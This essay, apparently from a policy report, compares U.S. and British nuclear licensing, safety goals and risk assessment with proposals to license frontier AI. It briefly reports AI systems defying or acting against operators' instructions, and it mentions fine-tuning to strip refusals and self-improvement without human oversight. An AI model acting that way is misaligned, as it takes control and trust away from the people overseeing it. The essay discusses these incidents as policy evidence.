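# Whether AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power, and Why AI Risk Is Hard to Define in Law

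## How nuclear power is regulated, and the basic terms of AI law

Nuclear power is one of the most closely supervised industries in the world. In most countries that use it, a government regulator must approve a reactor's design, site and operating company before anyone may build or run it, and inspectors keep visiting until the plant is dismantled. In the United States the regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created in 1974 to take over civilian nuclear safety from the Atomic Energy Commission. Legal scholars, legislators and heads of AI companies have proposed that governments supervise the most advanced AI in much the same way, with licences, inspections and a specialist agency.

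Drafters of such a law must decide what it covers and how much danger the public should accept. American nuclear lawmakers defined what they were regulating by isotope and gram, but they never defined the acceptable level of safety nearly as precisely. Most of the numbers people now quote as nuclear safety standards are nonbinding goals and benchmarks.

### The material and the machine

Congress wrote the main definitions into the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines "atomic energy" very broadly, as all energy from fission or any other nuclear transformation, but its controls mostly apply to particular materials and machines.

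The most important material is "special nuclear material", which under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for atomic energy covers plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 233 or 235, and any material artificially enriched with these. Isotopes are forms of one element that differ in the weight of their nuclei. Enriching uranium usually means raising its share of uranium-235, because uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction and uranium-238, which makes up more than 99 percent of natural uranium, cannot. Natural uranium and thorium fall into a separate class, "source material".

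A laboratory can settle whether a sample qualifies by measuring it, without considering what the owner intends or whether the sample is more dangerous in one building than in another. Lawyers call a provision like this a rule because it fixes in advance what counts, often with a number. A standard uses a word such as "reasonable" or "adequate" and leaves someone to judge what meets it case by case.

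Congress also let the regulator add materials to the list. Under the U.S. Code's *Special Nuclear Material* provision, the Commission must first find that the new material can release substantial quantities of atomic energy and that listing it serves the common defense and security. The President must agree in writing. The decision then goes to the energy committees of Congress and takes effect only after thirty days in session, unless the committees waive the wait. The NRC had never used this power as of July 2023, when it last reviewed its *Special Nuclear Material* web page, so the list Congress drew up in 1954 was still complete almost seventy years later. Good drafting is part of the reason, but physics is probably a bigger part, because few isotopes can both be made in bulk and sustain a chain reaction.

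The definition of a reactor is looser. The statute uses the term "utilization facility", which means equipment that the Commission has determined by rule to be capable of using special nuclear material in a quantity that matters for national security, or in a manner that affects public health and safety. Congress set these general criteria and left the Commission to write the rule that applies them. Congress has also had to amend the statute when the technology changed. In 2024 it added a definition of "fusion machine" and put the radioactive material that such machines produce in the same class as material from particle accelerators.

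Amounts matter too. The NRC's security regulations, which appear in the eCFR's *Definitions* (the eCFR is the government's running online edition of federal regulations), use a threshold called a "formula quantity". It is 5,000 grams or more of the most sensitive material, counted like this:

grams = (grams of U-235) + 2.5 × (grams of U-233 + grams of plutonium)

U-235 counts only if it is in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. A company might hold 3 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium and 1 kilogram of plutonium. The uranium contributes 3,000 and the plutonium 2.5 × 1,000, for a total of 5,500. That total exceeds the threshold for Category I, the highest of three security categories, though neither material would have exceeded it alone.

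The company might try to get back under the formula's threshold by moving the plutonium to another building, but where the NRC deems two of a licensee's sites close enough together, it adds up the material at both. The company could also blend the uranium down to 19 percent enrichment. The U-235 would then drop out of the formula and leave a count of 2,500, although the same 3 kilograms would still be there. Uranium changes little between 19 and 20 percent. The 20 percent threshold is a proxy, a measurable feature that a law uses in place of what the law is meant to control, in this case how useful the stock would be to somebody building a bomb. It is a good proxy because enrichment is physically connected to the danger, and because crossing the threshold takes equipment that is hard to hide.

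(The regulators' taste for rules goes a long way down. The same set of definitions specifies a security fence by the gauge of its wire, the three strands of barbed wire on top and an overall height of at least eight feet.)

### Licensing a reactor

Licensing means that an activity is forbidden until a regulator approves it. American reactors can be licensed through two established routes, which the National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023) describes in detail, or through a newer one for advanced designs.

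The older route is called Part 50, after its place in the regulations, and all but two of the country's large reactors took it. The company first applies for a construction permit. The NRC examines the site closely but needs only a general description of the reactor. During construction, the company applies for an operating license, which it must have before it loads any fuel. Opponents can challenge the staff's proposed decisions before a panel of administrative judges, then before the commissioners, and potentially in a federal court of appeals. This route lets a company start building before every technical question is answered, but the answers may later require expensive changes to a nearly finished plant.

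Part 52, which dates from the late 1980s, is meant to settle more disputes before construction begins. A single combined license authorizes both construction and operation, and it lists inspections, tests and acceptance criteria. Before fuel is loaded, the NRC checks that the company has met every item on the list. A vendor can also get a design certified in advance, so that later applicants don't have to defend it again, and a company can get a site approved before choosing a reactor. The main weakness of this process is that early approval tends to freeze the design. At Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, which were licensed this way, the builders found they needed significant modifications, and the changes contributed to long delays and much higher costs.

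Under either route, the applicant carries the burden of proof, and meeting it is expensive. The National Academies put the NRC's fees at many tens of millions of dollars and the cost of the applicant's tests, analyses and paperwork at many hundreds of millions. An applicant who does not supply the evidence does not get the license. When the startup Oklo applied to build a very small reactor, the NRC did not have to show that the reactor was dangerous; it stopped its review because it judged that the company had not adequately answered requests for information.

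The NRC continues to oversee plants after approving them. Reactor operators need individual licenses, NRC inspectors work at the plants, and the agency can order a shutdown. It can also order changes to an approved plant, which the industry calls backfits. The agency can require any change necessary for adequate protection of the public. But to require a change that would make an adequately safe plant safer, it must show that the gain in protection is substantial and justifies the cost.

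### How much harm the law accepts

The nuclear licensing system ultimately rests on the standard of "adequate protection," which comes from the Atomic Energy Act. Congress did not define the term, and the NRC has not given it a general definition. In 1990 the commissioners called it a case-by-case finding about a particular plant on a particular site, and decided that they did not need a generic definition. In practice, a plant that complies with the regulations is presumed to be adequately safe. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by Hossein Nourbakhsh for the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety, notes that lawyers use the term with "apparent precision" although its technical definition is not precise.

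The limit on radiation dose is the closest thing to a hard number in nuclear regulation. ABC News, in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026), gives the limit for members of the public as 100 millirem a year, about the dose from ten chest X-rays. The NRC has also long required its licensees to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below that limit, but in 2026 it proposed abandoning this principle. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*, reported at the end of August that the change was still being prepared.

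A yearly dose limit works well for a plant that is running normally, because inspectors can measure what it releases. It is not much help with the rare, very large accidents that people fear. For those, a regulator must state an acceptable probability and define the accident, and both proved difficult. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, and counted an accident as serious if it exceeded the radiation doses in the siting rules. In 1976 the advisory committee proposed the same figure, but for an accident with consequences similar to the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner, which made it a considerably different standard.

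The NRC finally adopted a policy in August 1986. It has two goals in words. People near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, without adding significantly to other risks. Two numerical objectives support them:

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all the other accidents that Americans are generally exposed to.
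- For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

These figures are relative. In absolute terms, industry guidance for advanced reactors, which the NRC endorsed with clarifications in 2020, uses an annual risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ (0.5 in a million) for early death and 2 × 10⁻⁶ (2 in a million) for death from cancer. Each figure is a thousandth of the background risk, which assumes that roughly one American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year and one in 500 dies of cancer. Regulators set acceptable nuclear risk relative to dangers that people already lived with and statisticians had already counted.

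Checking a reactor design directly against deaths per year among people nearby is difficult, because those deaths also depend on the weather, the evacuation and where people live. Engineers prefer to measure something closer to the reactor itself. In 1990 the commissioners described a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one in 10,000, as a very useful benchmark. Core damage means that the fuel loses its cooling and badly overheats. In 1997 the staff added a guideline of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year for a large early release, which is a significant escape of radioactivity that happens before people nearby have evacuated and could quickly make them ill. Neither figure appears in the 1986 policy, though people often attribute them to it.

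The 1986 policy suggested, for the staff to examine, that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define a large release exactly. In 1989 the staff proposed defining it as a release with the potential to cause one early death off the site. In 1990 they proposed an amount of radioactivity, with the amount to be filled in later. By 1993 they had concluded that at one in a million, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to stand in for, and the commissioners let them stop. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to define an AI catastrophe in a statute, because the staff gave up even though they had a physical quantity they could measure, decades of research and only one industry to consider.

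The goals are also limited to life and health, and the two numerical objectives cover only deaths. There is no goal for contaminated land, ruined property or people who can never go home, even though the NRC's staff cited Chernobyl in 1997 as evidence that such losses can be a major part of an accident. The staff reconsidered the question in 2000 and advised against a numerical goal, partly because their tools for predicting contamination at a distance were too weak.

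The safety goals are not legally binding. In 2000 the NRC's commissioners instructed the staff to write into the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. A year later they declined to issue the revised policy, so the 1986 text still stands. A plant with a calculated core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would not be breaking the law for that reason, though regulators might question its owner.

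### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers have to calculate a frequency of one in 10,000 years because no reactor has run long enough for anyone to observe it. They use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the frequency of triggering events with the failure rates of the systems meant to handle them.

Suppose that a plant loses its normal cooling once in a hundred years, which is 10⁻² a year. Two backup systems stand ready, either of which could cool the core by itself, and each fails one time in a hundred when called on. If the failures are independent, the frequency of core damage by this path is

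10⁻² × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ a year,

or once in a million years. None of the three inputs is exotic. A utility can learn from ordinary records how often cooling fails, and it can test a pump a few hundred times. The method turns modest, checkable numbers into a very small one that nobody could check directly.

The word doing the work is "independent". Suppose instead that one backup failure in ten has a cause that disables both systems together, such as a flood in the room they share, or a technician who makes the same mistake on both. The chance that both are out is now about 0.1 × 10⁻², or one in a thousand, where before it was one in ten thousand. The result becomes

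10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ a year,

ten times worse. (Two separate failures can still coincide, but that adds less than a tenth to the total.) A third identical backup would not help much. On paper it would bring the independent figure down to 10⁻⁸, but if the shared cause takes out all three, the real figure stays near 10⁻⁵. So the quality of a PRA depends less on the multiplication than on whether the analysts have thought of everything that the backups have in common.

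A full assessment repeats this exercise for a long list of triggering events and adds up the results. It can also estimate how much radioactivity would escape, and then how many people would be harmed. The benchmarks combine in the same way. If core damage happens at most once in 10,000 years, and the containment building fails in at most one in ten of those accidents, then releases through a failed containment happen at most once in 100,000 years. A hundred reactors, each exactly at the core damage benchmark, would together have one core damage accident a century on average.

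For the first two decades of civilian nuclear power, nobody could do any of this. Regulators picked out the accidents they considered credible, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and required several layers of protection in case one failed, an approach engineers call defense in depth. According to the NRC's history, officials did not directly address the question "how safe is safe enough?" The first real answer was the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975, which worked through accident sequences at two actual plants. It drew attention to small leaks and human error, whereas regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe. The study attracted a lot of criticism, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary after outside reviewers concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty.

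Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The accident, a small leak compounded by human error, greatly improved PRA's reputation. It also led a presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry to recommend that the agency explain what level of safety it was aiming for, which led to the 1986 goals. In 1988 the NRC asked every operator to search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. It did not require PRA, but most operators used it, with what the history calls "varying quality".

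In March 2011 an earthquake cut Japan's Fukushima plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. The backups had looked independent on paper, but they were on the same coastline, so one tsunami could disable them together. Analysts have since paid more attention to natural hazards and to accidents that strike several reactors at once. In the United States, the disaster also revived the debate about damage to land and property, and the NRC's staff offered to explore a policy on offsite damage alongside the safety goals. In 2013 the commissioners chose to update their cost-benefit guidance instead.

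The NRC's advisers wrote in 1987 of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk", citing patchy data, imperfect physics and the near-certainty that any analysis leaves something out. They still thought that regulators would make better decisions with PRA than without it. The commissioners agreed on both points, and concluded in 1990 that the results were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. The NRC has kept its older prescriptive rules and uses PRA to help decide which ones to tighten and which it could relax. Requiring AI developers to prove a probability of disaster before they may proceed would go further than the NRC, which declined to require this of the reactors it was licensing at the time.

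### The British alternative

Britain regulates the same hazard with far fewer detailed rules. The Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches 36 standard conditions to each site licence it grants, many of which only require the operator to have adequate arrangements for matters such as maintenance, training or emergencies. The operator chooses the arrangements and must then defend them in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for a stated use. The regulator's specialists look for flaws in the safety case.

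In British law, "safe enough" means that an employer has reduced risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The courts explained in a 1949 case about a coal mine that employers must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a modification costs £10 million and prevents harm worth £5 million. An American regulator who wanted it added to an adequately safe plant would struggle to show that the benefit justified the cost. A British operator would quite possibly have to install it anyway, because a cost of twice the benefit is arguably not grossly disproportionate.

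Under the British system, the government does not need to know in advance what a safe plant looks like. A company with a new design must write a new argument that it is safe, but the government does not have to write new rules. The drawback is that because the company writes the argument, inspectors need expertise and some stubbornness to tell a sound case from a well-presented one. The American system is also less different than it used to be, since the NRC has gradually moved towards setting objectives and letting operators work out how to meet them.

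### The basic terms of AI law

An AI law needs its own equivalents of isotopes, grams and reactors, and it has to build them from a small technical vocabulary.

A model is the trained core of an AI system. It consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the software that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The weights are not written by hand but set through training, in which a computer shows the model an enormous number of examples, or gives it tasks and scores the results, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve its performance. Developers therefore have no plan showing what each weight does, as a reactor's designers have for its valves. They choose the data and the training method, but they do not choose, and often cannot predict, everything the finished model will be able to do.

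Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

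A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 190 years for this, and 10,000 such chips would need a week if they ran at full speed, which they never do. Lawmakers like to use training compute because developers can estimate it before training starts and because it is just a number. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law treats a model as covered or presumptively risky. It is roughly equivalent to the 5,000-gram threshold in the definition of a formula quantity.

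A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, though statutes define the phrase in different ways. The term is awkward for lawyers because it is relative. Whether a material is plutonium doesn't depend on what else people discover, but a model can leave the frontier because a competitor releases a better one, even though its own abilities, including any dangerous ones, stay the same.

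Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on much less data and at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to summarize patient records, while someone else might fine-tune the same model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The company that made the model and the person who last changed it may have no connection, so lawmakers have to decide which of them is legally responsible for the result.

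Whether strangers can do that freely depends on how the developer releases the model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw the service. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights file. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run, copy and fine-tune the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

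People often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, but safety engineers distinguish them. A hazard is a thing or condition that can cause harm, such as a reactor core or a model able to help design a weapon. Risk combines how likely a given harm is with how bad it would be. Two reactors with identical cores present the same hazard, but if one is ten times less likely to melt down and the consequences would be equal, it carries a tenth of the risk. Similarly, a model has the same capabilities whether its weights sit behind a monitored service or on a public website, but the likelihood that somebody does harm with it may differ greatly. The definition of special nuclear material identifies a hazard, while the 1986 safety goals concern risk. A compute threshold is like the definition, in that regulators can use it to decide which models to examine but not to estimate how likely any of them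 is to hurt anyone.

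## The argument from nuclear power to AI, premise by premise

People who say that governments should treat AI like nuclear technology may be thinking of arms treaties, international inspectors or the national agencies that license power plants. These institutions deal with different dangers, so a good argument for copying one may not justify copying another. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) distinguishes them more carefully than public debate usually does, treating them as separate options, each with its own advantages and drawbacks.

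### Treaties, inspectors and licenses

Control of nuclear weapons is a matter between states, and the central treaty is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It recognizes five countries as nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring the weapons. Writers on AI mostly draw on this history when they worry about rivalry between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes one such proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers could each attack the other's AI infrastructure, and the threat would deter both from trying to dominate through superintelligence. Politicians also compare AI to nuclear weapons. In February 2025, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

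The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons, but it does not license reactors and cannot shut one down. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment above some threshold of capability or computing power. Scholars have discussed the idea a great deal since, and Hatz found that most of them stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules even though it has physical material to look for.

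Altman also made the third comparison, which concerns domestic licensing. Six days before OpenAI published its IAEA proposal, he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to take the license away.

### Microsoft's version

The latest prominent advocate is Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. In a November 2023 interview carried by Global News, he said he saw no existential threat from AI "over the next decade". Three years later, Smith (2026), in *AI safety can't wait*, wrote that AI systems had defied instructions during the year and that the technology was moving faster than society's ability to keep the public safe. He wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, explains that the government could then halt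 the release of a frontier model it considered too dangerous. The law would also bar private companies from building AI to break encryption and from letting AI improve itself with unlimited compute and no meaningful human oversight.

Some of this resembles the licensing of power plants. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), the white paper that accompanied the post, calls for compulsory government testing before release at "the true frontier". Other parts are closer to how governments handle weapons research. In the white paper, Microsoft asks legislators to prepare powers to restrict computing resources or permit "stronger public control", and Smith told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 "maybe that compute should be in a national lab". There is also a large exemption. According to Constantin, Microsoft would leave open-weight models out of the government tests, to spare smaller developers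 rules they can't meet. Nuclear regulators make no such allowance for small companies, as Oklo discovered. The case for testing before release is, if anything, stronger for open models, because nobody can recall one if it turns out to be dangerous.

Smith's nuclear examples are fairly weak. *Microsoft's president compares AI's most dangerous capabilities to nuclear power* (Sataua, 2026) quotes him as writing that in fields such as nuclear power "the most advanced research is confined to governments and national laboratories". That is true of weapons design. In nuclear power, national laboratories do much of the basic research, but private companies design new reactors and propose new kinds of fuel plant.

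The other example, in Sataua's paraphrase, is that private companies can generate nuclear electricity but aren't permitted to possess the fuel that powers nuclear submarines. As stated, this is wrong. American submarines run on highly enriched uranium, and NRC's *Fuel Fabrication* page lists two plants licensed to possess it in the largest quantity category: Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, and the BWXT plant in Lynchburg, Virginia. Both belong to a private company, BWX Technologies, and make fuel for the Navy under government contracts and NRC regulation. NRC's *Major U.S. Fuel Cycle Facility Sites* lists both as active. Power Magazine describes the Erwin site as one of the few in the country licensed to store and process highly enriched uranium for naval propulsion. Exchange Monitor's *BWXT works with NRC to license new nuclear facility* reports that the company will apply in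 early 2027 for a license to enrich uranium for defense and naval propulsion.

Smith would have been correct to say that no company may hold submarine fuel without a license and that a company that makes it works for the government. But that precedent favors licensing dangerous AI work over moving it into a national laboratory, because the United States lets a private firm handle some of its most sensitive nuclear material under guard and inspection.

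### The argument

Set out in full, the case for licensing AI goes roughly like this:

1. AI could cause harm on a nuclear scale.
2. Nuclear licensing keeps such harm rare, at a bearable cost.
3. It does so through features that AI has, or that lawmakers could give it: a defined material, a few fixed sites, a well-understood physics of failure and an agreed measure of harm.
4. So governments should license AI in the same way.

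Advocates seldom spell it out like this, and I-know-it-when-I-see-it comparisons are easier to make and harder to check.

### How big is a nuclear-scale harm?

"Nuclear scale" covers an enormous range of harm. A warhead exploding over a large city could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and a full-scale war could kill much of humanity. The worst reactor accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about thirty people within months. A group of UN agencies and governments estimated in 2005 that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed, and other estimates are much higher. The Fukushima accident forced more than 150,000 people from their homes, but the radiation killed very few of them, if any.

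Advocates of AI licensing often invoke the danger of nuclear weapons but propose an institution modeled on the NRC, which regulates power plants and was not designed to prevent nuclear war. If advanced AI could kill millions of people, a system built to prevent accidents like Chernobyl might be too weak, which may be why Smith turns to national laboratories. But AI does not need to be nearly that dangerous to justify licensing. A realistic chance of killing a few thousand people, or of forcing people out of a region for years, is enough to justify licensing a reactor, and it is hard to see why it wouldn't be enough for an AI model.

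Gibbons raises a different problem, which is how the harm would happen. A president who orders a nuclear launch could kill millions of people directly. An AI executive who releases a model harms nobody directly; the damage comes later, when other people use the model maliciously at scale, perhaps to develop a biological weapon or attack infrastructure. Nuclear law deals with malicious people by keeping the material away from them, which is why highly enriched uranium is kept behind fences and guards. An AI company can't do the same without giving up most of its business, because it makes its money by giving as many people as possible access to the model.

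AI systems that act against their operators' instructions fit the comparison with nuclear power better, because they can cause harm that nobody intended, as a reactor accident can. Microsoft cites several such incidents from the second half of 2026. These are good evidence that developers don't fully control their models, but much weaker evidence of how many people an uncontrolled model could kill, which the comparison of scale depends on.

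There is also less agreement about the danger of AI than there was about the bomb. Several of the works that Hatz reviews contrast today's arguments over AI with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima, after which no government needed persuading that the bomb was dangerous. This disagreement is a much greater obstacle to a treaty than to national licensing, because rival states must all believe in the threat before they will accept limits, while Congress often regulates hazards that some experts dismiss.

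### What nuclear licensing has achieved

Supporters of the nuclear model can point to a good American record. Commercial reactors in the United States have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years between them, and radiation from an accident at one of them has never demonstrably killed a member of the public. One large plant, Three Mile Island, suffered a serious core accident. At the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000 reactor-years, the expected number would have been

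4,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.4.

One accident is compatible with that, but also with a true rate several times better or worse.

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the American benchmark. The figure mixes good designs with bad ones and counts a single tsunami three times, so it is a poor guide to the risk from a new reactor. But all five had official permission to run. In 2012 an inquiry by the Japanese parliament blamed the Fukushima disaster on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. Japan had licenses and inspectors but, by the inquiry's account, no regulator willing to make the industry do things it didn't want to do.

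The more common complaint in America is that the regulator is too strict. President Trump's executive order of May 23, 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, cites the drop in completed reactors. Companies completed 133 civilian reactors that the government authorized between 1954 and 1978. Only two reactors authorized since then, Vogtle 3 and 4, have entered commercial operation.

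Regulation is probably part of the explanation, given the cost of an application and the trouble over design changes at Vogtle. But utilities had begun canceling reactors in the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast and borrowing had become expensive. We can't know how many plants would have survived under a more relaxed regulator. If many would have, the caution led to deaths as well as financial losses, because coal plants kept running in their place and coal smoke kills people every year. The NRC's safety goals set no limit on deaths from power plants that run because a reactor was never built.

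An AI regulator would face a worse version of the same problem, because developers replace their best models every few months, while a reactor review can take years. A licensing system that approved as few frontier models as the NRC has approved new reactors would amount to a ban. People who want AI development to stop may see that as an advantage of the nuclear model, but neither Altman nor Smith asked for a ban.

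### The fight over radiation and the regulator

The nuclear model is also changing while people argue about copying it. The dispute starts with a fairly technical assumption called the linear no-threshold model (LNT). It holds that the chance of cancer rises in direct proportion to radiation dose, all the way down to zero, so that no dose is perfectly safe. A common estimate is a 5 percent chance of fatal cancer for each sievert, a large unit of dose. The yearly public limit of 100 millirem is a thousandth of a sievert. On the LNT model, a person who received the full amount would therefore take on a risk of about

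0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵,

or one in 20,000. That is twenty-five times the figure of two in a million that engineers use for the NRC's cancer goal. Real doses near nuclear plants are far below the limit. The "as low as reasonably achievable" rule, or ALARA, follows naturally from LNT: if every bit of radiation does some harm, every cheap reduction is worth having.

Nobody can check the model directly at such low doses. LNT predicts that if 100,000 people each received 100 millirem, five more of them would die of cancer. About 20,000 would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone would shift that number by a hundred or more from one such group to the next, so five extra deaths would be undetectable.

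The 2025 executive order uses this uncertainty to argue against the rule. It calls models of this kind scientifically unsound, on the grounds that they lead regulators to require protection against radiation below natural levels, and it told the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA. By contrast, a National Academies committee judged in 2006 that a linear model best fit the available evidence, and AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) objects that the government is discarding well-established methods without well-researched and tested alternatives. AI Now seems right on this narrow point, since doubt about LNT at low doses doesn't establish what a regulator should use instead. But even if LNT were true, ALARA could be a bad rule if companies have been spending large sums to avoid tiny doses, which is a question about money that radiation biology can't settle.

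The order also set an eighteen-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and brought the NRC's rules under closer White House review. In June 2025 Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson. Supporters of these changes argue that commissioners get blamed for accidents but get no credit for the electricity a safe plant produces, so they will be too cautious unless elected officials push back. The AI Now Institute calls the result politicization. It also blames the AI industry, saying the industry's claims that it urgently needs power have put "unprecedented pressure" on nuclear regulators.

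Both sides have a point about incentives, but Japan's experience suggests that weak regulators can be more expensive than slow ones. This is an awkward time to model an AI regulator on the NRC, because some of the companies it would license are big electricity customers whose demand has already helped to loosen the NRC's rules. Those companies would presumably take an even closer interest in the rules of their own regulator.

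### Chips, weights and uranium

Critics mostly dispute the claim that AI has, or could have, the features nuclear regulators rely on. In 2023 Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London think tank, argued that the nuclear governance model would not work for AI. Ian Stewart argued similarly in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that year, and Hatz cites him for the point that AI is digital and hard to detect.

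The difficulty shows up clearly in bookkeeping. Nuclear inspectors rely on a material balance:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Inspectors can detect missing uranium by measuring how much is left. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors find 89.5, the missing half kilogram needs to be explained. This method can't detect the theft of an AI model's weights, because copying them leaves the originals in place. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up only 200 gigabytes, which fits on a thumb drive. Security staff can monitor their networks for copying, but if they miss it, checking the original weights later won't reveal it.

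The usual reply is to regulate the chips, which are physical objects. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized processors. A handful of companies design them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines used to print their circuits. Ten thousand such chips fill a large hall and use roughly as much electricity as ten thousand American homes, so governments can find the building. Hatz reports that Mauricio Baker, an arms control analyst, thinks inspectors could reduce the difficulty of verifying an AI treaty to a level nuclear inspectors have handled, if they focus on hardware and someone develops the methods in advance.

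Even supporters of this approach concede that chips differ from uranium. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect. IAEA inspectors can wipe a surface and find traces of highly enriched uranium long after the material has gone, whereas a chip that helped to train a dangerous model looks the same as one used for weather forecasting. A better comparison is with a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium. Controlling centrifuges is worthwhile because it makes the dangerous material harder to produce, but it matters much less once someone has produced that material. Similarly, controlling chips can give a regulator time and a chance to examine a model before release, but it is much less effective once someone has published the model's weights. Hatz notes that the spread of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

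### Private companies and general purposes

Critics also object that private companies lead in AI, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) calls the lack of state involvement a departure from the history of nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, and expresses doubt that companies can keep very powerful AI safe and secure on their own. Gibbons notes that Americans are uneasy that one president can order a nuclear launch, and worries that the unelected heads of the leading AI companies also make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people.

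This is a serious objection to treaties, because the people who control the technology would not be the ones signing. But it is a weak objection to licensing, since private companies own most American power reactors and the NRC routinely regulates them. Licensing AI would still be politically harder because of how the two industries began. Until 1964 the federal government owned all the special nuclear material in the country, so companies entered the industry on the government's terms. AI companies already own their models and data centers, so Congress would have to impose conditions on people used to working without them.

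A more fundamental objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. A power reactor makes heat for electricity and little else. The same AI model can summarize patient records, write software and answer questions about pathogens, so a license for the model would cover all of these uses. In the online magazine AI Frontiers in 2025, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn called nuclear nonproliferation the wrong framework for AI and preferred to govern it sector by sector, roughly as governments regulate the uses of electricity. That would work well for a medical chatbot, which a health regulator can examine, but less well for a model that could help design a weapon, because no sector's regulator is responsible for that problem before the weapon exists.

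Defenders of the comparison answer that governments had to negotiate the line between safe and dangerous uses of nuclear technology too. The NPT originally promised its members the benefits of "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for uses such as digging canals. Governments later abandoned the idea because such a device is hard to tell from a bomb. IAEA rules let a country take nuclear material out of normal inspection to fuel a submarine. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran capped uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent, a figure based on bargaining as well as physics.

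This reply shows that AI law does not have to wait for a natural boundary. But the diplomats who negotiated over Iran's uranium enrichment agreed on what a percentage of uranium-235 was and how to measure it, so they were choosing a point on an existing scale. AI negotiators would have to agree on a scale before they could choose a limit.

American officials licensed reactors for almost two decades before the first full risk assessment, so licensing does not require a complete theory of how reactors can fail. But they understood from the beginning how a chain reaction starts and stops.

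### What could be borrowed without the rest

Hatz's review is the fullest survey of how scholars use the comparison. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works on AI risk or governance that explicitly drew on the nuclear domain, and then searched their reference lists. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations or did not engage enough with a nuclear case. The remaining 43 fall into four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

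The comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ. Nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for discussing deterrence and stability. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The United States took such a plan, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Some researchers take this as a warning that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

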